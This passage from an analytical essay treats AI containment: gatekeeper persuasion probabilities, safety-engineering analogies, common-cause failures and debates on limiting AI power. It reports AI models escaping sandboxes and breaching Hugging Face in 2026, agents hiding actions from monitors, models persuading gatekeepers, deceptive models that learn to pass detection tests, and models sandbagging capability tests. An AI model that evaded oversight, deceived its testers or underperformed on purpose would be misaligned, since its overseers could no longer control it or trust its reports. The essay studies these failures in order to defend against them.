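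A better test would give gatekeepers a large sum that they lose if they release the system, tell them they are facing an AI, and compare the AI's success with a trained human team's. The AI-box games had roughly the right form, but they were too few and too secret to be conclusive.

### Requiring several people

Vermeer and Heitzenrater treat people as "side channels", ways to get round a security protocol without breaking it. They hypothesize that a system's success in persuading a human is "not assured" and that trying also risks detection. They propose splitting secrets and requiring several people to authorise an action. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary, is sceptical of much of the RAND report but finds this part stronger. It quotes the report's claim that several people in series could make AIvan's chance of success "vanishingly small", and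 replies that this would be exciting if true.

Suppose that three people must all agree before a system gets a network connection, and that the system can persuade each of them 30 per cent of the time. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all three give in is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027,

or 2.7 per cent. But if the same argument works on everyone whenever it works on anyone, the three people will give in together, and the chance is 30 per cent. The second and third gatekeepers then add nothing.

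The truth is probably somewhere in between. Suppose that in 5 per cent of attempts the system finds an argument that works on everybody, and that otherwise the three people decide independently. If each person still gives in 30 per cent of the time overall, the chance that all three give in is about 6.7 per cent. Adding more people can't reduce it below 5 per cent, so a laboratory with ten gatekeepers might be barely safer than one with four or five.

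The evidence on independence is mixed. Tuxedage's advice to find what moves a particular opponent suggests that an argument that works on one person may fail on the next. But Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI systems' advantage held on all ten policy issues and in most of the groups they examined, so the same general approach seems to work on very different people, though that is different from one argument persuading everyone at once. Three engineers with the same training and manager may also be more alike than three random members of the public, and the third may agree mainly because the first two have.

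Laboratories can make gatekeepers' decisions more independent by choosing people from different professions or organisations, keeping them from discussing a request until each has decided, and giving one of them the evidence without contact with the system. That person can still make a mistake, but the system can't adapt its argument to their replies.

As with the repeated escape attempts discussed earlier, the system's overall chance also depends on what happens after a failure. Suppose that it can keep trying, but that the gatekeepers report half of all failed attempts and the operators shut it down after a report. On each attempt, it succeeds with probability 0.027 and gets reported with probability 0.973 × 0.5 = 0.4865, so its chance of ever succeeding is

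0.027 / (0.027 + 0.4865) ≈ 0.053,

or about 5 per cent. If the same argument works on everyone, the figure is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.35), or about 46 per cent.

The same calculation for other levels of persuasion gives the system's chance of ever getting out:

| Chance of persuading each person in one attempt | One gatekeeper, or three who all yield to the same argument | Three independent gatekeepers |
|---|---|---|
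| 10% | 18% | 0.2% |
| 30% | 46% | 5% |
| 60% | 75% | 36% |
| 90% | 95% | 84% |

These figures apply only if a system's chances stay the same between attempts. In practice, they might rise as the system learns from each refusal, or fall as the gatekeepers become more suspicious. If the three independent gatekeepers report only a tenth of failed attempts, the 5 per cent becomes 22 per cent, so a gatekeeper who refuses but tells nobody is much less useful than one who reports every request. Reporting helps only if the operators act on it.

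Even 5 per cent would be far too high if a release could kill a great many people. Suppose that the operators want the chance of eventual release to be no more than one in 1,000, and that gatekeepers still report half of all failed attempts. A single gatekeeper would have to give in no more than about once in 2,000 attempts. Nobody has shown that people are that reliable, and the AI-box games make it hard to believe. If release required three independent gatekeepers to agree, each could give in about 8 per cent of the time, which seems much more achievable against a system only as persuasive as a skilled human. A system that persuades each person 60 per cent of the time would raise the chance of release far above the operators' limit, even though it would still fail with any one person in two attempts out of five.

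If gatekeepers don't report failed attempts, a much less persuasive system can escape. A system that wins over a gatekeeper in 1 per cent of conversations has about a 63 per cent chance of getting out within 100 conversations. And if some argument works on everyone, adding gatekeepers or choosing them carefully doesn't help. The operators would then have to make sure that nobody who talks to the system can release it, for example by leaving out the network hardware. The system might still persuade someone to obtain and install the hardware, but that would take longer and give other people more chances to notice.

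## Conventional safety engineering and what it assumes

Safety engineers prefer measures such as leaving out the network hardware, so that no gatekeeper can give a system access to it. They would rather remove a danger than guard against it, and would rather guard against it with a device than rely on someone's vigilance. This approach has made some very dangerous machines acceptably safe, but engineers developed most of its methods for hazards that don't try to get around safeguards.

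### How the methods work

Suppose a chemical company runs a tank in which a reaction gives off heat, and the tank will burst if it gets too hot. Its engineers begin with a hazard analysis, in which they go through the design part by part and ask what could make each flow, temperature or pressure higher or lower than intended, and what would happen then. They find that the cooling pump might stop. If they can't avoid the danger by using a smaller tank or milder chemicals, they add safeguards, most of which have a counterpart for AI.

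| Method | For the tank | For an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | A second pump with its own power supply | A second monitor that works differently from the first |
| Fail-safe | A spring opens the relief valve if the power fails | An agent's permissions expire unless someone renews them |
| Circuit breaker | A trip stops the supply of chemicals above a set temperature | A program pauses the system when it crosses a set limit |
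| Least privilege | The operator can change the flow but can't disable the trip | An agent can open only the files its task needs |
| Licensing | A regulator inspects the plant before it opens | A regulator approves a model before anyone trains or releases it |

Circuit breakers are most useful when a process moves faster than people can react. In 2012 faulty trading software cost the American firm Knight Capital more than $400 million in about 45 minutes, while its staff tried to work out what was wrong.

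Some regulators also require a safety case. After a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain made offshore operators write one for each installation. The operator has to show that the platform is safe enough, so the regulator doesn't have to prove that it is dangerous. A safety case holds only for a given context, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. A case for running a model without internet access therefore doesn't justify connecting it.

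A safety case can also be worthless. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review found that the aircraft's recent safety case was full of errors. The people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for more than 30 years.

### The targets and the record

The American nuclear regulator adopted numerical safety goals in 1986. Under these goals, a reactor should add no more than 0.1 per cent to either the existing risk of accidental death or the existing risk of death from cancer for people living nearby. Nobody can measure such small additions directly, so the regulator also uses a target that engineers can calculate. A reactor's core should suffer serious damage no more than once in 10,000 years of operation.

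Engineers list the sequences of failures that could damage a reactor's core and multiply the chances of the steps in each sequence. For example, if a reactor loses outside power once in 20 years, and all its backup power then fails one time in 1,000, this sequence happens once in 20,000 years.

The world's power reactors have run for a total of about 20,000 reactor-years. If each had exactly met the target, the expected number of damaged cores would be two, and the repeated-exposure formula gives an 86 per cent chance of at least one. Five cores have melted down: one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. This count leaves out some smaller accidents in which fuel melted, mostly at early reactors. One meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years is worse than the target, though not wildly so. All five reactors started up before the regulator set the target,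 and only one was American.

Aviation regulators worked backwards from past accidents. They found about one serious accident per million flight hours, of which roughly a tenth came from failures of the aircraft's own systems. They then assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible failures that could destroy it, and divided the permitted risk equally among them:

10^−6 × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 10^−9.

Each such failure should therefore happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. To be 95 per cent confident of this from testing alone, a manufacturer would need about three billion flight hours without a failure, or 340,000 years of flying. Manufacturers instead calculate the rate from what they know about the parts and how they fit together.

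This has worked well. IATA, the airlines' trade association, counted seven fatal accidents in about 40 million flights in 2024. But the calculation can be badly wrong if an assumption is false. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software repeatedly pushed the nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Boeing had assumed in its analysis that pilots would quickly recognise the problem and correct it.

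Laboratories that handle dangerous viruses are a closer comparison, because they have to contain something that can multiply if it escapes. They have failed several times. In 1978 smallpox from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, killed a medical photographer who worked in the building. The SARS virus infected researchers at laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing in 2003 and 2004, and the Taiwanese laboratory had the highest biosafety rating. In Beijing, researchers wrongly believed they had inactivated the virus and moved it to a less secure room. Nine people fell ill and one died. In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus leaked from a research site in Surrey, probably through damaged drains, and infected cattle nearby.

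No common reporting system covers the world's laboratories, so nobody can calculate an escape rate to compare with the figures for reactors and aircraft. All these outbreaks stayed small because health officials quarantined people or vets slaughtered herds. Similarly, a leak from an AI laboratory does less harm if people outside can still stop what gets out.

### Perrow and Leveson

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. His main example was Three Mile Island, where a valve stuck open. A control-room light showed only that a signal to close had been sent to the valve, but the operators took it to mean the valve was shut. They concluded that the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling.

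Perrow thought two properties make such accidents inevitable. One is complexity, which lets parts affect each other in ways nobody expected. The other is tight coupling, where one event follows another too quickly for people to step in. He also warned that safeguards add complexity, so they can create new accidents. AI agents that write programs and pass work to one another seem to have both properties.

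His conclusion depended on the consequences of an accident as well as its likelihood. He recommended abandoning nuclear power and nuclear weapons, but only improving aircraft and chemical plants. The main weakness of his theory is that it gives no rate, so an accident "some day" could mean one a year or one in a thousand years. Flying has also become much safer since he wrote, partly because investigators learned from so many crashes. Nobody could learn from an accident that caused human extinction.

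In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), the engineer Nancy Leveson treats safety as a problem of control, because an accident can happen even when every part does what its designers specified. NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in 1999, probably in this way. The sensors correctly detected the jolt of the landing legs unfolding, and the software, working as specified, treated that signal as touchdown and switched off the engines while the craft was still in the air.

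On Leveson's account, a controller needs a goal, a way to act on the process, an accurate model of it, and a way to observe its state. People who oversee an AI system can have the first two, such as a rule against unauthorised access and a switch that stops the program. But their model of the system is poor because its behaviour emerged from training. Observing it may also become harder. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that monitoring gets more difficult as models become more capable. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, want developers to prove that their safeguards are adequate before a model crosses an agreed capability limit. For the first limit, Altman and Brockman propose criteria that focus on whether people can still monitor the model.

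Leveson's theory fits AI better than simply counting broken parts does, but an ordinary process doesn't try to influence its controller. Unlike a boiler, an AI system might learn which readings make its operator relax, so its overseers have to ask whether it can affect what they see.

### When safeguards fail together

Defence in depth means putting several safeguards in series, so that harm requires all of them to fail. Suppose that a laboratory has four, each of which fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all four fail together with probability

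0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001,

or once in 10,000. Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that defeats all four at once. The shared cause occurs with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The remaining failures add only about 0.09^4, or 0.00007, so the total is about once in 100. The laboratory is a hundred times less safe than it thought.

| Number of safeguards | No shared failures | 1% of failures shared | 10% of failures shared |
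|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 90 | 1 in 55 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 900 | 1 in 100 |
| 8 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |

If a tenth of safeguard failures have a cause common to all the safeguards, going from four safeguards to eight barely makes a laboratory safer. Reducing that share to a hundredth makes the laboratory about nine times safer with the same number of safeguards. Adding gatekeepers likewise does little if they all yield to the same argument.

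Fukushima was a common-cause failure of this kind. The earthquake cut the outside power, and the tsunami then disabled all but one of the plant's emergency diesel generators. Having many generators didn't help much because the same water could reach nearly all of them. Engineers try to prevent such failures by putting backups in different places and making them work on different principles.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask how far methods of motivation control share their failures. They compare seven methods against seven conditions that might defeat them. Three methods fit easily into the way companies now train models: rewarding answers that people rate highly, using another AI system to supply the ratings, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. All three are vulnerable to the same five conditions:

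- Capabilities jump suddenly or go far beyond human level.
- The model learns early in training to feign good behaviour.
- Training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, spreads bad behaviour to other tasks.
- Judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- The model behaves well in training but draws the wrong lesson for new situations.

Combining these methods may therefore give little extra protection. Dung and Mai consider debate and representation engineering a more promising pair. In debate, two AI systems argue before a judge, while representation engineering changes the internal patterns that produce a model's behaviour. Only the last condition on their list clearly causes both to fail. But nobody has shown that debate works in a leading model.

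Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it has some unresolved problems. For example, their summary table lists a method called iterated amplification as not vulnerable to deception or collusion, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both. They also list shared weaknesses without showing how often each one arises, so a developer can't tell whether the shared portion of failures is nearer 1 per cent or 50. Still, their argument is a good reason to keep containment even if motivation control seems to work, because containment doesn't depend on the model's dispositions.

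### Hazards that look for gaps

The calculation above describes safeguards that fail by chance, but a hazard that searches for a way through can do much better than chance. A lock with four wheels of ten digits each has 10,000 possible combinations, and a thief who has to guess the whole combination may need to try them all. If each wheel clicks when it reaches the right digit, the thief can solve the wheels one at a time in at most 40 tries. The number of wheels and the 1 in 10,000 chance that a random setting opens the lock are then poor measures of its security.

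A storm can't learn from breaching one sea wall how to breach the next, but a persistent AI agent may be able to keep whatever access it has gained and work on the next barrier from there. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) warned that a model's persistence on long tasks gives it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. During limited internal use, such a model failed in ways that the tests before deployment had missed.

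Security engineers have long dealt with opponents who search for weaknesses, so their methods are a better guide than the reactor designer's calculation. They try to deny an attacker feedback such as the lock's clicks, change passwords and keys after a suspected breach, and assume that some barriers will fail. They also respond to failed attempts. For example, if the lock shuts permanently on the fifth wrong digit, the thief who can hear the clicks has only a 0.7 per cent chance of opening it.

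Nuclear plants are already engineered to withstand both accidents and attacks. American regulators specify how strong an attacking force each plant must resist, and mock attackers test the guards about every three years. But a safeguard against one opponent can help another. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, airlines fitted cockpit doors that hijackers couldn't force. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot used such a door to lock out his captain and flew the aircraft into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board.

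An AI agent working inside a company is more like an insider, such as a co-pilot, than an outsider, such as a hijacker. Organisations have defences against insiders, such as requiring a second signature on a payment, but they also rely on employees being few, slow and afraid of prison. AI agents may be numerous, fast and unafraid of prison.

### Applying the methods to AI

More than 100 contributors from 13 countries helped produce *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026). Its companion report on AI agents sets out ten principles, and an engineer from the chemical plant would recognise most of them. They include testing an agent before deployment, checking its behaviour while it runs, getting human approval for irreversible actions, and building an off-switch that the agent can't tamper with.

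Under least privilege, as the companion report describes it, an agent should have only the access its current task needs, and should lose that access when the task changes unless someone authorises more. It should also be isolated from both sensitive files and the network, because an agent that can reach one may use it to reach the other. Governments in several countries recommend least privilege for agents, but it isn't yet an enforceable rule.

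Casper and Mindermann say that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that companies need stronger incentives to use them. This supports the critics' view that much of the problem is ordinary engineering. But Casper and Mindermann are less confident about groups of agents, where methods are still being researched. The companion report warns that errors can spread and build up when agents share components, a concern close to Perrow's.

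On 29 September 2026 OpenAI proposed that companies write a safety case before each major run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers would review the safety case, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them could veto the run. Managers would be accountable for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

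The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that OpenAI wants records that an agent can't alter, and that the proposals don't cover deployment. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admits that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed.

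Aviation regulators reached one in a billion with decades of accidents to start from and aircraft whose parts they understood. AI developers have neither. Anthropic, which published sketches of safety cases in 2024, thinks a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety is probably infeasible and hopes instead for a limit on the probability of catastrophe. To show by testing alone that a model causes a disaster in fewer than one run in a million, a developer would need about three million runs without a disaster. The runs would also have to resemble real use, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. OpenAI's proposals would therefore block a run if the model recognises tests too often.

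The vetoes are better than no review, but the people who hold them work for the company. A reactor's operator needs approval from someone outside the company who doesn't profit from the electricity. OpenAI's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) called for mandatory national safety requirements that depend on a model's capabilities. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi wasn't sure that OpenAI's plan for safety cases would be enough, but thought it would be "miles ahead" of current practice if the company carried it out in full. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that safety cases were in use.

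### The breaches of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped test environments meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Three days later, an alert at OpenAI led its staff to the cause. They stopped the tests, paused some training, and tightened isolation and monitoring. On 20 September, another OpenAI model gained limited internet access through a configuration error, and the company suspended training of its most capable models for the rest of the month.

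EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat* reports that Anthropic admitted its Claude model took unintended actions against outside organisations, including some US government websites, and that the White House then told AI firms to secure their systems. Anthropic later began restricting its newest models' internet access.

Much of what went wrong at OpenAI would be familiar to industrial accident investigators. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that the company missed several warnings. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in late May one team saw agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission. The people who dealt with a resulting outage in July didn't understand how serious this was. OpenAI had also run these tests without the safeguards it uses for customers. With the customer version's instructions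 and controls, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure in the same test fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach.

If that is right, the models got past an organisation that wasn't using the barriers it had. But OpenAI improved its monitor partly by studying this incident, so the monitor's success on it is weaker evidence that it will work on the next one. A hundredfold reduction may also leave many attempts. If agents would otherwise attack in one run out of ten, they would still attack about ten times in 10,000 runs. Outside review of the company's account is also limited. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine only 7 to 13 July, which leaves out the warnings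 in May.

There is also good evidence that the barriers themselves were too weak. OpenAI had tested and validated the isolation, but the models got past it by combining previously unknown flaws. The models were far from all-powerful. Almost all the tasks they discussed came from a set of 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. They got in one another's way, and some kept working for days after finding the answer, for no extra credit, because they misunderstood how the test would score it. Models this disorganised got past the barriers they faced, but they would probably not have got past those of a well-run laboratory with every safeguard switched on.

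The September incident came after OpenAI had started strengthening its defences. The company then set teams of agents to attack them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found additional, previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training on 1 October. In a separate review, METR and Redwood had found a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has repaired every weakness affecting the safeguards on its released products, but the reviewers haven't verified this.

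Security engineers are supposed to find flaws this way, but it is harder to know how many remain. If two teams each find 20 flaws, and ten are the same, they have found 30 between them. A standard estimate puts the total at 20 × 20 / 10 = 40, which leaves ten undiscovered. This works only if the teams search independently. Two copies of the same model will tend to find the same flaws, which makes the estimate too low. A more capable model may then find flaws that both copies missed.

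The two readings of these breaches are therefore compatible. Each lapse was ordinary and so was its remedy, but every large organisation has lapses, and most of them do no harm because nothing is looking for them. When a mechanic leaves an aircraft panel unlocked, for example, no other part of the aircraft tries to open it. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company itself blamed alignment as much as security. Either better barriers or models that didn't keep searching for weaknesses would have helped.

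To keep the lapses and the search apart, OpenAI added monitoring that uses about 20 per cent of the computing power needed to run the monitored models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern, and staff should then pause the activity if they can't show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under these targets, a pause could take an hour, which is fast for people but longer than it took Knight Capital to lose its money.

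OpenAI has gone further by training its most advanced models without live internet access, using stored copies of web pages instead. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) describes some of the difficulties. An OpenAI security engineer said in September that thousands of researchers build and change the training environments, which need many different tools. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had doubted whether full disconnection would be worth the burden for a company acting alone, since research teams would practically have to move into the data centres.

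Stored pages work well while a model is learning, but an agent can't use them to book a customer's flight. OpenAI accepts that sandboxing and monitoring matter more during training, and that alignment and other controls become more important as a model gains access to the outside world. So before the model can do most of the work people will pay for, the company has to loosen the barrier it strengthened most after the breaches.

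## Keeping capable systems from gaining power

When a company connects a model to the outside world, safety depends less on the barrier around the model than on how much power the model can gain beyond it. Narayanan and Kapoor think people should have focused on this all along. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute divides the fear of losing control into two steps, in which growing capability gives AI systems growing power and that power leads to a loss of control. They accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, so they think people have to prevent one of those steps.

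Narayanan and Kapoor say that people who worry about superintelligence tend to give up on keeping capable systems from gaining power, and try instead to make sure that very powerful systems have good motives. Their own approach is to let systems become very capable but stop them from getting enough power to cause a catastrophe. A system could then be brilliant and still unable to do much harm, like the accountant whose signature the bank won't accept.

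They prefer regular audits, reversible actions, and monitoring that calls someone in when a system behaves unexpectedly. They don't want a person to approve every action because that would remove most of the benefit of automation, so either the reviewer would start approving everything or the company would lose to a less careful competitor. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI, similar to how factory workers now spend much of their time programming and watching machines.

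### Defences outside the model

A model often can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. For example, a request for a persuasive email to a company's employees may look the same whether the email is for a marketing campaign or a fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want the main defences to be where an attack would take place. Defences against fraudulent email include spam filters, browsers that block malicious websites, and staff training. Defences against biological weapons include checks on people who order dangerous materials.

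These defences count as containment because they work the same way whether the attacker is a criminal using an AI system or a system acting against its owner's wishes. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to help defenders find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers discover them. Google, for example, has added language models to its tools for testing open-source software.

### Earning access

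A well-known thought experiment imagines an AI system that is told to make paperclips and takes over the world's resources to make more of them. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody would have given such a system the means to do this. They imagine a robot asked to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it make important decisions. They think organisations generally require a technology to work reliably on less critical tasks before they use it for more critical ones.

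Their best evidence comes from self-driving cars. Waymo expanded cautiously and became the leader in safety. Cruise, a more aggressive rival, lost its licence and later closed. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture.

This kind of trial should catch a system that is careless or takes instructions too literally. It is much less useful against a system that behaves well to gain access. Suppose that one borrower in 100 is a con artist who always repays small loans to qualify for a large one, and that honest borrowers repay each small loan 99 per cent of the time. An honest borrower has about a 90 per cent chance (0.99^10) of repaying ten in a row, while a con artist always does. A borrower who has repaid all ten is therefore slightly more likely to be a con artist than before, with the chance rising from 1 per cent to about 1.1 per cent.

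Organisations may also give access to systems that haven't proved reliable. This is one of the objections in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. It gives the example of the social network X's chatbot, Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an update. X briefly took Grok down and then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it questions. The reply also cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without their hospitals having made any decision about its use.

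Asking a chatbot for advice gives it less power than letting it order drugs, so these examples don't show that the most critical jobs go to unreliable systems. But AI Futures Project also argues that the most aggressive users determine how quickly AI spreads, and that the most important users are AI companies, governments and armed forces. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis. And in the breaches of 2026, models gained access that nobody had granted them.

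### Deception as an engineering problem

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception. They call it "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one", which developers should address before and after release. Progress in AI makes deception easier to carry out but also easier to detect, and the people running a system can look for deception by examining the system's internals.

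They are right that a deceptive system need not be undetectable, and nobody has shown that a very capable one would always win. But some engineering problems are much harder than others, and detecting deception can get harder depending on how developers respond to what they find. Suppose ten of 100 candidate models are deceptive and a test catches nine of them. If the developers discard those nine, only one of the remaining 91 is deceptive. If they instead retrain the nine until all of them pass, and three pass only by hiding their deception better, four of the 100 are deceptive and the test catches none of them.

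Examining a model's internals is also of limited use while nobody understands most of what is there. Carlsmith lists this opacity among the main obstacles to restricting what AI systems can do. Another obstacle is that a model may deliberately do badly on a test of its abilities so that its developers think it needs fewer restrictions.

### People working with AI

Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism also depends on their claim that there is no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than "people acting with the help of AI". If they are right, the capability gap between a system and the people guarding it stays small, because those people always have the tools that the system has.

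In one sense this is nearly always true, because anyone who can ask a superhuman system for its answer and copy it will do as well as the system. Narayanan and Kapoor say that in chess, where machines are much faster, a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the program. But deferring is safe only if the program gives its honest answer. A guard who relies on an AI system's advice about whether to trust that same system has gained nothing. The premise therefore helps with containment only if people can check the advice or have some other reason to trust the system.

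Narayanan and Kapoor think tasks like chess are rare. On most important tasks, they expect human performance to be close to the best possible, because the remaining errors come from chance. They offer two predictions to test this. One is about persuasion, and the other is that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the humans work in teams and use simple automated tools.

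### How much room forecasters have

Researchers often measure forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the true chance of an event is *p* and someone forecasts *q*, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)^2.

The first term is the part due to chance, which no forecaster can remove. The second is the forecaster's own error. If an event has a 70 per cent chance and someone says 60 per cent, the expected score is 0.21 + 0.01 = 0.22. A perfect forecaster's expected score would be 0.21, which is barely better.

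Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* calculates that professional forecasters on the platform Metaculus score about 0.13 better than someone who says 50 per cent every time. That person would score 0.25 and a perfect forecaster would score 0, so the professionals score about 0.12 and nobody can beat them by more than that. An unknown part of the remaining 0.12 is due to chance. In sport, prediction markets improve on the 50 per cent forecast by only about 0.04.

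AI Futures Project accepts that some forecasting error is unavoidable but sees no reason why humans should already be near the limit. In the 1980s, researchers might have named professional pundits as the best possible forecasters. Researchers later identified "superforecasters", ordinary people with exceptional records, and then found ways to combine many forecasts into better ones. This suggests that earlier estimates of the limit would have been too low, but it doesn't show how far today's best forecasts are from the real limit.

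### The results to late 2026

Metaculus (2026) reported in February that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI, but projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. Humans took the top two places in its spring cup, which was open to humans and AI systems, and a bot came third. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* then reported that forecasters on Metaculus gave a bot only a 15 per cent chance of winning the summer cup.

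Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems came first, second and fifth in the cup that ended on 5 September, with humans third and fourth. The winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The questions included how much oil would cost and whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centres. Human forecasters already use AI for research, so some of the bots' human competitors probably had help from AI.

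This striking win came in one competition with a large element of luck, so it can't settle Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. The entrants weren't necessarily the world's best forecasters and mostly worked as individuals. Many questions weren't about geopolitics, and all the questions resolved within about four months. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, calls such tournaments "exhibition results" but says AI is now close to human performance. The forecaster thinks AI's main advantage is diligence. In half an hour, it can do research that would take the forecaster a week, such as reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

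A larger comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, also reported in July that the best AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. But its human forecasts date from 2024, so the researchers had to estimate how those people would do on today's questions. They plan a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026.

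Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the result. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but its criticisms are directly relevant to the prediction. The superforecasters in the 2024 round worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas research has found that teams do better. Good Judgment also points out that one earlier AI model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown, so the model might have done little more than copy them.

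Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous forecaster, adds in the post *The copier line* that none of the 527 forecasters tested on ForecastBench by August had reliably beaten those prices. The 527 include the leading AI system and the superforecasters' median forecast. A bot that copied the price would therefore look about as good as the experts.

So far, AI appears to have caught up with good individual forecasters on short-term questions. The prediction would be refuted if AI meaningfully outperformed well-equipped teams, but nobody has shown that it does. There is also little evidence yet about harder kinds of question. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year ago, researchers asked AI systems how one event would affect the chance of another, and the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. This matters for gaining power because a system choosing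 between plans has to predict the effects of each.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and worked on the AI Futures Project's reply, thinks one or two more years should settle the matter. If AI levels off near the best humans at forecasting, he would take Narayanan and Kapoor's other predictions more seriously. AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* expects AI to become only slightly better than humans, because many events are close to coin flips. It also doubts that forecasting is an important test of Narayanan and Kapoor's wider view.

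The doubt seems justified, at least for containment. To gain access, a system must find weaknesses in software and procedures. Flaws in a program are not chance events, so a system that searches faster can find more of them without facing a limit like the irreducible error in election forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore be right about elections and still wrong about the abilities that matter most for escaping.

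Narayanan and Kapoor don't seem to have revised the prediction. In *At a glance*, they list their most important essays. Those from 2026 cover topics such as the reliability of AI agents, AI governance and software engineers' jobs, and one from August argues that agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. None of the titles mentions forecasting. In Yascha Mounk's 2026 interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan repeated that many bottlenecks separate AI's capabilities from its effects, which he expects to unfold over decades. He and Kapoor are expanding the original essay into a book, planned for 2027 according to their 2025 follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*.

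### What it would take to restrict a superintelligence

Carlsmith agrees that people should try to limit what capable systems can do, but expects this to become much harder as the systems improve. He divides a system's environment into processes that watch for bad behaviour, like the guards in a prison, and everything else, like the bars. Monitoring processes can respond to something new but may be slow or mistaken. A system might carry out all its harmful actions within a few seconds, too quickly for a monitor to stop them even if it recognised every one. Fixed barriers can block actions without detecting them, but someone has to know where to put the barriers.

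Limiting capabilities can't be the whole answer for a superintelligence, because a system that is worse than people at important cognitive tasks isn't superintelligent. People would also have to control its environment, and Carlsmith expects them to need superhuman help to do that. Researchers are studying how to use AI systems to guard other AI systems, even when the guards might side with the system they are watching.

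A stronger hypothesis is that only another superintelligent agent could deny a superintelligence a decisive strategic advantage. If this is true, people can't rely on containment alone, because they would first need a superintelligent agent whose motives they trusted. The hypothesis depends on three claims:

1. Stopping the system takes intellectual work that humans can't do.
2. Only a superintelligent agent can do that work.
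3. The defenders can't make up for worse thinking with more resources, better access or an earlier start.

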